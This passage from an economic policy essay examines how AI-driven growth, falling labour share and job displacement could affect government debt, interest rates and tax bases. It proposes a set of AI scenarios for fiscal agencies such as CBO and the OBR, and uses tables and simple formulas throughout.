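real interest rate = impatience + growth in consumption / willingness to postpone consumption

If impatience is 1 percent a year and people expect their consumption to grow by 10 percent, the real interest rate is 11 percent when the last term is 1 and 21 percent when it is 0.5. Korinek and Lockwood consider values below 1 the most realistic for that term. With growth of 12 percent and an interest rate of 15 percent, both in cash terms, debt in the table would reach about 153 percent of GDP.

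The theory describes a typical household that expects to share in the gains. If most of the income went to a few owners who reinvested it, or if workers saved more because they feared losing their jobs, interest rates could be much lower. Dynan and colleagues note other effects in both directions. Shareholders whose wealth has already risen might spend more, while higher rates might lead other households to save.

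If investors expected a boom, they would demand higher interest rates before tax revenue rose. If the government paid 8 percent interest for five years while growth remained at 4 percent, debt would rise from 100 to about 132 percent of GDP before the boom began. If the boom then did not come, the government would still owe the added debt.

Long-term debt protects a government from such a rise for a while, because the government pays the new rate only on bonds it issues afterward. Suppose the primary deficit is again 2 percent of GDP, existing debt pays 4 percent, and growth and the rate on new debt both suddenly rise to 12 percent.

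| Share of remaining old debt refinanced each year | Debt after ten years (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| All | 120 |
| One-third | 102 |
| One-sixth | 94 |
| One-twelfth | 86 |

A surprise boom therefore helps governments at the expense of people who bought long-term bonds before it. This gain happens only once. After the old bonds mature, debt starts to rise again unless the government closes its primary deficit.

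### Whether bond markets expect it

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that long-term interest rates should already be high if investors expect explosive growth soon. Rates would rise because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, as do people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Rates were low in early 2023, so the three researchers concluded that investors saw little chance of either explosive growth or catastrophe in the following decades.

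Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi provide more direct evidence in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which studies US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Expectations of faster growth should have raised them, but investors may also have become less worried about catastrophe, which would lower yields.

Low yields can't rule out a small chance of a boom. Suppose investors think short-term rates will average 3.5 percent over the next decade without a boom and 12 percent with one. Ignoring any risk premium, the ten-year yield would be about 4.4 percent if they saw a 10 percent chance of a boom, and nearly 8 percent if they saw a 50 percent chance. The actual US yield was 4.1 percent at the end of 2025, which fits a 10 percent chance much better than a 50 percent chance.

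Technology companies' spending suggests they are more optimistic. *Brief #13* from the Windfall Trust, a group that studies how to share the gains from AI, summarises work by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, who calculate how much growth would justify the current spending. Assuming that companies build data centres until another one would earn no profit, they find that GDP would need to be 5 to 58 percentage points higher by 2030. The range is too wide to use as a forecast, and companies can overinvest, as many did in the internet boom. Bond investors can also be wrong, and many may not have thought about AI.

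### What to tax when wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood show that raising taxes on wages can't make up for a collapsing labour share. The most a government can collect from labour, as a share of output, is:

maximum revenue = labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when taxes rise. The table uses 0.5.

| Labour share of output (%) | Tax rate that maximises revenue (%) | Maximum revenue (% of output) |
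|---|---|---|
| 67 | 75 | 50 |
| 40 | 83 | 33 |
| 20 | 91 | 18 |
| 10 | 95 | 10 |

American governments at all levels together collect about 25 percent of GDP in tax. If the labour share were 20 percent, they couldn't raise that much from wages at any tax rate. If it were 40 percent, they could, but only at tax rates that voters would probably reject.

As long as people still consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. This tax applies to everything people spend, whether the money comes from wages, profits or existing wealth, and it doesn't discourage saving if the rate stays constant. Raising all US tax revenue this way would require a rate of about 37.5 percent, because consumption is about two-thirds of income. If an investment boom reduced consumption to 40 percent of income, the rate would have to be 62.5 percent.

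Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents heavily. A rent is a return above what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile, such as the profit from a monopoly or from owning scarce land. Taxing it doesn't discourage the investment, but tax authorities struggle to tell a rent from the reward for a risky bet that paid off. Taxing the normal return on capital discourages saving, so Korinek and Lockwood would do so only if evasion or administrative problems limited the consumption tax.

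They apply the same reasoning to proposed AI taxes. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, would work as a consumption tax if it applied only to final consumers. A tax on chips or robots would make productive investment more expensive, so it should wait until AI systems own much of the economy and reinvest their earnings. At that point, taxes on wages and consumption would miss most of the output.

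For that last stage, Korinek and Lockwood compare the economy to a growing tree that people can harvest. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on AI-owned capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If people are less willing to postpone consumption and capital earns 20 percent a year, the best rate is about 11 percent. The formulas imply that capital would then grow by about 7 percent a year, compared with 15 percent under the lower tax. The best rate therefore depends heavily on people's preferences, even in a model without politics.

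The Tax Policy Center prefers broader taxes on capital income, arguing that narrow taxes on tokens or windfall profits are unlikely to raise enough to change the path of US debt. Price and Suresh suggest regulation, special taxes or even nationalisation if a few companies make very large profits. The disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood is partly practical, because most rich countries already have a value-added tax they could raise, but the United States has no national consumption tax.

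### Profits earned abroad

A country that imports its AI faces a further problem, because the AI company may pay tax on its profit elsewhere. Governments across the OECD collect about a third of the cost of employing someone in tax, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). Suppose a firm replaces a worker who costs $60,000 a year with an AI service that costs $24,000, and keeps the difference as profit. The government loses $20,000 in tax on the worker and, with a 25 percent tax on profits, gains $9,000 from the firm. If the AI company were domestic and its whole fee were profit, the government would gain another $6,000. Until the worker finds another job, the net loss is $5,000 if the AI company is domestic and $11,000 if it is foreign.

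*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, a study for the Windfall Trust by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates these effects for an average OECD country. Across six scenarios, tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly unchanged to 15 percent lower. After subtracting the cost of support for displaced workers, the loss reaches 28 percent.

In the mildest scenario in the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world*, AI displaces 12 percent of workers, but domestic companies and consumers keep most of the gains and the budget barely changes. This suggests that who receives the gains matters at least as much as how many jobs disappear.

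If a government normally collects a third of GDP, losing 28 percent of its revenue means losing about 9 percent of GDP a year. Adding that loss to the earlier example with 12 percent growth and a 6 percent interest rate would bring debt to almost 150 percent of GDP instead of 73 percent. This combination is pessimistic, because growth that fast would probably leave more to tax, but it might be realistic for a country whose companies pay most of their gains from AI to foreign providers.

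*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model. When governments tax labour more heavily than capital, automation puts more pressure on the budget unless the share of output going to publicly funded services falls.

International agreements could help countries tax foreign profits, but the Financial Times notes that President Trump has rejected the OECD's deal on a global minimum corporate tax. A country can more easily tax consumption on its own, because consumption taxes depend on where the customer lives. Consumption taxes would also reach some gains that income taxes miss. If the firm in the example cut its prices instead of raising its profit, its customers would have $36,000 more to spend on other things, and the government would tax that spending.

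### Which parts of an official model fail first

The assumption that benefits and tax thresholds rise only with prices would become unrealistic within a few years. At 10 percent real growth, the economy is 2.6 times as large after a decade. A benefit that costs 10 percent of GDP and follows prices would then cost only 3.9 percent. If all primary spending started at 30 percent of GDP and stayed the same in real terms, it would fall below 12 percent. The projection would show surpluses so large that no government would leave them unspent. Indexing tax thresholds to prices would cause the same problem. If wages grew by 10 percent a year, a full-time British worker on the minimum wage would start paying the 40 percent tax rate in about six years, instead of in the late 2060s as the OBR estimates.

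Earnings indexing wouldn't solve this if wages stopped following GDP, and "unchanged policy" would then have no obvious meaning.

Pensions funded by payroll taxes would run short of money as soon as total wages fell. Suppose US compensation dropped from 58 to 20 percent of GDP over a decade of 10 percent annual growth. Payroll tax revenue would be about 11 percent lower in real terms, in an economy 2.6 times as large. Social Security would run short even though its current benefits, about 5 percent of GDP today, would cost only 2 percent of the larger GDP. An official report would correctly project that the fund was insolvent, but the country could still afford the pensions.

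A fixed labour share would hide this problem, because the model would convert all the extra growth into wages and payroll tax. Simply lowering the share isn't a safe correction. The European Commission divides TFP growth by the labour share to get long-run productivity growth, so cutting the share from 65 to 20 percent would raise that growth from 1.2 to 4 percent, and a share of 5 percent would give 16 percent. The equation therefore produces explosive growth if labour becomes unimportant, but can't show how quickly that would happen or who would receive the income.

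Mortality tables would probably be the last assumptions to become badly wrong, because medical advances need testing and people who live longer add to pension costs only gradually. If life expectancy at 65 rose from 20 to 25 years and the retirement age stayed the same, there would eventually be about a quarter more pensioners. An economy growing by 10 percent a year could easily pay for them. The danger is greater if AI transforms medicine but not the rest of the economy. Agencies may also be slow to notice that death rates are falling faster, as the US Social Security actuaries were after 1999.

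## How an agency could add AI scenarios to its projections

An agency can show how AI might affect the budget by publishing a few separate scenarios alongside its main projection, without rebuilding its model. No official projection yet combines faster growth from AI with falling employment and a falling labour share.

| | Horizon | Growth range | Employment | Labour share | Interest rates | Spending and benefit rule | Probabilities |
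|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Trustees | 75 years | Productivity 1.33–1.93% a year | Unemployment 3.5–5.5% | Recovers in every case | Rise with growth | New benefits follow wages, existing ones follow prices | Yes, from simulations |
| CBO scenarios | 30 years | TFP half a point above or below baseline | Follows demographics | No visible shift | Rise with growth | Much spending stays at its baseline amount | No |
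| OBR | 50 years | TFP 0.2–1.3% a year | Fixed unemployment rate | Fixed, with a separate tax estimate if wages halve | Same at any growth rate | Earnings or GDP in the baseline, partly fixed in real terms in productivity scenarios | No |
| European Commission | To 2070 | Productivity 0.9–1.5% a year | Same hours at any growth rate | Fixed | Not linked to growth | Each country's pension law | No |
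| Japan's pension ministry | About 100 years | TFP 0.2–1.4% a year | Higher in faster-growth cases | Fixed | Investment returns differ by case | New pensions follow wages, existing ones follow prices, less an adjustment | No |
| Dynan and colleagues | 30 years | TFP 0.5 or 1 point above baseline | Up to 6% of workers displaced | Falls in one case | Rise with growth | Mostly CBO's rules | No |
| Yale Budget Lab | To 2035 | Productivity 1.8% or 2.5% a year | Full, or lower participation | Falls in a follow-up study | Rise with growth | Spending held steady | No |

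### How indexing changes the gain from growth

The spending rule explains much of the difference between these results. In CBO's scenarios and the OBR's main higher-productivity scenario, faster growth reduces debt largely because some spending stays at its baseline amount. If spending and tax thresholds instead follow earnings or GDP, as in the OBR's baseline, most of that reduction disappears.

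A simple example separates the rule from everything else. Suppose a government has debt of 100 percent of GDP, revenue of 18 percent and non-interest spending of 20 percent. Growth is 3.5 percent and the interest rate is 4 percent, both in cash terms. After 30 years, debt is 180 percent of GDP. Now add half a point to both growth and the interest rate:

- If all spending stays at the dollar amounts in the first projection, debt reaches only 135 percent of GDP.
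- If half of it does and the rest grows with GDP, debt reaches 157 percent.
- If all spending grows with GDP, debt reaches 180 percent again.

Holding the interest rate at 4 percent, as the OBR would, lowers the last figure to 160 percent.

Indexing also affects debt when growth doesn't change. The OBR projects debt of about 300 percent of GDP in 2075-76, but only 210 percent if benefits other than the state pension rise with prices. That reduction is three-quarters as large as the one in its main higher-productivity scenario. A reader who sees only the debt figure can't tell whether a government has become richer or its benefits have become less generous.

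Neither rule suits every programme. CBO leaves its projected spending on food aid and health insurance subsidies unchanged when growth rises. Dynan and colleagues point out that fewer people would then qualify, so CBO probably projects slightly too much spending. Britain's state pension follows a third rule, the "triple lock", which raises it each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 percent. The OBR found that earnings growth was not the highest of the three in eight of the rule's first 13 years, and expects the lock to cost about three times the original estimate by 2029-30. If AI held pay growth to 2 percent in cash terms for 30 years, the pension would rise by about 16 percent relative to pay. An agency that linked pensions only to earnings in its projections would miss this cost.

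### Climate change as a precedent

Agencies have already had to include a large, uncertain, long-run risk in their fiscal reports with climate change. The OBR estimated the cost of cutting emissions in 2021 and the cost of climate damage in 2024, then combined the two in July 2025. It identifies three ways climate change affects public finances: mitigation (moving away from fossil fuels), damage from a hotter climate, and adaptation to reduce that damage.

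In the OBR's central case, global temperatures rise to just under 3°C above pre-industrial levels. By the early 2070s, British GDP is 8 percent lower than it would otherwise be. Lower productivity and employment reduce tax revenue. The government borrows an extra 2.0 percent of GDP a year before interest, and debt is 56 percent of GDP higher. Mitigation costs the government £803 billion by 2050-51. Two-thirds of that is lost revenue, mainly because drivers stop buying petrol. Together, damage and mitigation add 74 percent of GDP to debt.

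The OBR then varies both the climate and the government's response:

| Climate scenario | Debt in the early 2070s compared with the central case (points of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Warming stays below 2°C | −26 |
| Same warming, smaller loss of GDP | −29 |
| Same warming, larger loss of GDP | +63 |
| Government pays a larger share of investment costs | +3 |
| Government pays a smaller share and replaces lost motoring taxes | −40 |

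Uncertainty about how much a given amount of warming would harm the economy matters more than the difference between the two temperature paths. AI may be similar, since the experts in the survey behind Yale's study disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. Scenarios that varied only the speed of AI progress would leave out most of that disagreement.

The OBR describes some risks without putting numbers on them, including the cost of adaptation and tipping points that could cause irreversible changes. It also keeps a register of 50 fiscal risks. In the 2025 review, 12 had increased since 2023 and nine had decreased.

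Some climate effects have since moved into the baseline. Britain is legally committed to reaching net zero emissions by 2050, so the OBR's 2026 baseline includes public investment to meet that target and a fall in emissions-related revenue from 1.6 to 0.5 percent of GDP. The baseline still excludes the risk that climate damage will reduce productivity. An agency taking this approach to AI would add a tax on AI services to the baseline once Parliament had passed it, but keep uncertain job losses in the scenarios.

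CBO started with a small average effect for climate change. In 2020, the journalist David Lawder reported that CBO had included climate change in its long-term budget outlook, expecting it to reduce annual growth by 0.03 percentage points and leave GDP 1 percent lower in 2050. CBO has also estimated narrower effects, such as hurricane damage. In slides from 2023, it put expected annual damage at 0.16 percent of GDP in 2016 and 0.22 percent in 2075.

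CBO later paid more attention to extremes. CBO's *The Risks of Climate Change to the United States* focuses where possible on the 5th and 95th percentiles, because both the physical changes and their economic effects are so uncertain. Shirley and Swanson (2025), in *The Effects of Climate Change on GDP in the 21st Century*, explain how CBO built the distribution for GDP. In simplified form, they calculate:

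chance of a GDP effect = sum over temperatures of (chance of that temperature × chance of the GDP effect at that temperature)

They fit a separate distribution to each published study, then average the distributions, giving more weight to the more relevant studies. They also give extreme outcomes more probability than a normal distribution would, partly because each study's estimate of its own uncertainty could be wrong. They estimate that warming after 2024 will lower US GDP in 2100 by 4 percent on average, with a 5 percent chance of lowering it by at least 21 percent and a similar chance of raising it by at least 6 percent.

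CBO still treats AI as it treated climate change in 2020, including a small central effect in its baseline but publishing no estimates of unlikely, extreme outcomes. An agency could replace temperature with AI capability in the formula, but it would have fewer studies to average.

The White House took a simpler approach in the president's budget for 2023, which showed the long-term fiscal outlook under a single climate scenario with high emissions and high damage (CEA and OMB, 2023).

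The comparison with AI is limited because temperatures rise over decades, while AI could change the economy between two editions of a report. Climate scenarios also mostly show costs, so they don't tempt governments to spend money before they have it. But they show that an agency can publish estimates it expects to revise. In one year, the OBR raised its estimate of the GDP loss from 5 to 8 percent and its estimate of the effect on debt from 33 to 56 percent of GDP.

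### A workable AI module

Four scenarios would probably be enough. One should assume that AI has little effect, because the British and American baselines already include some growth from AI that may not happen. Another should be far outside historical experience. The other two should differ in whether workers share in the growth or are displaced by it.

The table applies four illustrative cases to the government in the earlier example, whose debt would otherwise reach 180 percent of GDP. The interest rate stays half a percentage point above cash growth. For every 10 percent of GDP that moves from wages to profits, revenue falls by 1 percent of GDP, which roughly matches the tax rates Dynan and colleagues use. Each 10 percent fall in employment adds 0.8 percent of GDP to spending on support for people without work. These costs build up steadily over 30 years.

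| | Little AI effect | Shared gains | Displacement | Far outside history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth (% a year) | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Employment after 30 years, compared with baseline | Same | Same | 10% lower | 50% lower |
| Labour share after 30 years (% of GDP) | 58 | 58 | 43 | 20 |
| Interest rate on debt (%) | 3.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Debt if spending stays at its baseline amount (% of GDP) | 199 | 94 | 171 | −143 |
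| Debt if spending keeps its share of GDP (% of GDP) | 180 | 180 | 217 | 305 |

The two spending rules give the most different results in the extreme case. The government pays off its debt and accumulates assets worth 143 percent of GDP if spending stays at its baseline amount, but debt reaches 305 percent of GDP if spending stays at a constant share of GDP. Neither outcome is a plausible forecast, but the gap shows how much depends on how the government uses the proceeds of growth. The displacement case is more worrying for ordinary budget planning, because debt ends up only slightly below the baseline under one rule and well above it under the other.

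An agency should set growth, employment, the labour share and interest rates together, because they constrain each other. For small changes:

growth in real pay per hour = GDP growth − growth in hours worked + growth in the labour share

In the displacement case, real pay per hour grows by about 1.3 percent a year, slightly less than the 1.5 percent in the baseline. In the extreme case, it grows by about 8.6 percent a year for people who still have jobs, which might happen if the remaining work were scarce and valuable. If competition for jobs instead kept real pay at today's level, the labour share would have to fall below 2 percent. An agency that chose the employment and labour share figures separately could easily publish a case that implies an implausible wage.

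Interest rates need similar care. In the extreme case, if spending kept its share of GDP, lowering the rate from 12.5 percent to 8 would reduce debt from 305 percent of GDP to about 159. The OBR could get consistent wages and interest rates by running AI assumptions through its model of household saving and work. In July 2026, it used that model to isolate the effect of an older population, by combining Britain's projected population structure for 2075 with the productivity and pension rules of 2025. In that simulation, average hours fell by nearly 8 percent, hourly wages rose by about 4 percent and GDP per person fell by 5 percent.

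The module should report income per person as well as debt, because people can be much better off even when the debt ratio hardly changes. CBO has done this for its growth scenarios. The American Action Forum reports that in the 2024 edition, an extra half a percentage point of TFP growth raised income per person in 2054 by $20,800, and half a point less lowered it by $17,400.

The agency should also announce in advance which developments would make it reconsider the cases. Small changes in productivity growth take too long to detect, but a three-year average above 3 percent would be about two standard errors above a trend of 1.6 percent. Other triggers could include a 2-percentage-point fall in the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 outside a recession, or a labour share that keeps falling when the agency projected a recovery. Payroll tax data would be useful because they arrive quickly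 and are revised less than GDP.

A trigger should lead to a published review rather than an automatic change in assumptions, because something temporary, such as the rebound after a recession, could set off the productivity trigger. If the agency left its assumptions alone, it would have to explain why. That requirement might have led the OBR to stop assuming sooner that British productivity would recover.

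Finally, the agency should keep the results out of its baseline, as CBO does by publishing its alternative scenarios in a separate report. But it should state how much growth from AI the baseline assumes in every decade. CBO does this only for the first ten years, so anyone who adds an AI scenario to CBO's baseline risks counting some of that growth twice.

### Would the numbers look too precise?

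A debt figure of 217 percent of GDP looks far more exact than the guesses behind it. Dynan and colleagues didn't attach probabilities to their scenarios because they considered doing so "exceedingly difficult". Readers may also ignore the warnings and quote whichever scenario suits them.

Round numbers, two results for each case, and a simple spreadsheet that lets readers change the assumptions would help. An agency could add probabilities later, as explained in the discussion of stochastic projections. Leaving AI cases out doesn't prevent misuse, because other people create their own. The Irish Times, for example, presented CBO's faster-growth scenario as an AI boom. A baseline debt figure for 2075 is just as uncertain as an AI case, but agencies publish it because it helps governments see the pressures ahead.

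### Does the law allow it?

CBO's baseline and the Social Security Trustees' projections generally have to follow current law. British law forbids the OBR from considering the effects of alternative government policies. An AI scenario in which Congress raised taxes on capital, or Parliament introduced a basic income, could therefore fall outside an agency's remit.

These rules restrict assumptions about policy, not about growth, which all three bodies already vary. The second indexing rule is closer to the legal limit because it changes how spending behaves. The OBR has dealt with this by presenting different indexing rules as interpretations of unchanged policy. Its charter requires it to explain its assumptions wherever the government has not set a long-term policy, and since 2022 has given it more freedom over what its annual sustainability report covers. Two of CBO's 2025 scenarios vary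 budget conditions instead of the economy. Agencies can therefore probably run both indexing rules without new legislation, as long as they leave new taxes and benefits to others.

### Would governments spend the growth before it arrived?

This is the most serious objection, because Congress did much the same in 2001, when it cut taxes after CBO projected large surpluses.

An optimistic growth assumption can change a fiscal projection by a large amount of money. The current US administration expects the economy to grow by 3.0 percent a year, while CBO expects 1.8 percent. The administration may attribute only part of this 1.2-point gap to AI, but the gap is about twelve times the AI effect in CBO's baseline and larger than the additional growth in any scenario that Dynan and colleagues modelled.

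After ten years of 3.0 percent growth, GDP would be about 12 percent larger than CBO projects. At CBO's average tax rate, the government would collect about $1 trillion more in 2036 and roughly $5 trillion more over the decade. If Congress committed that money to tax cuts or new programmes and growth stayed at 1.8 percent, debt in 2036 would be about 131 percent of GDP instead of 120, not counting the additional interest.

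The administration made this assumption without an official AI scenario, so withholding one wouldn't prevent similar optimistic assumptions. Publishing one could make the assumption easier to check. Under CBO's population and participation figures, total hours worked would grow by only about 0.2 percent a year, so 3.0 percent GDP growth would require output per hour to grow by about 2.8 percent. The last long period when American productivity grew that fast was 1948 to 1973. The module would also show how little 3.0 percent growth would reduce the debt ratio if interest rates and spending rose with it.

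When an agency estimates a bill's cost, it can leave out AI revenue until that revenue appears in the tax data, though it can't stop a government from spending early. Congress could go further and make tax cuts that rely on faster growth take effect only when revenue reaches a set level. Several American states already use such triggers.
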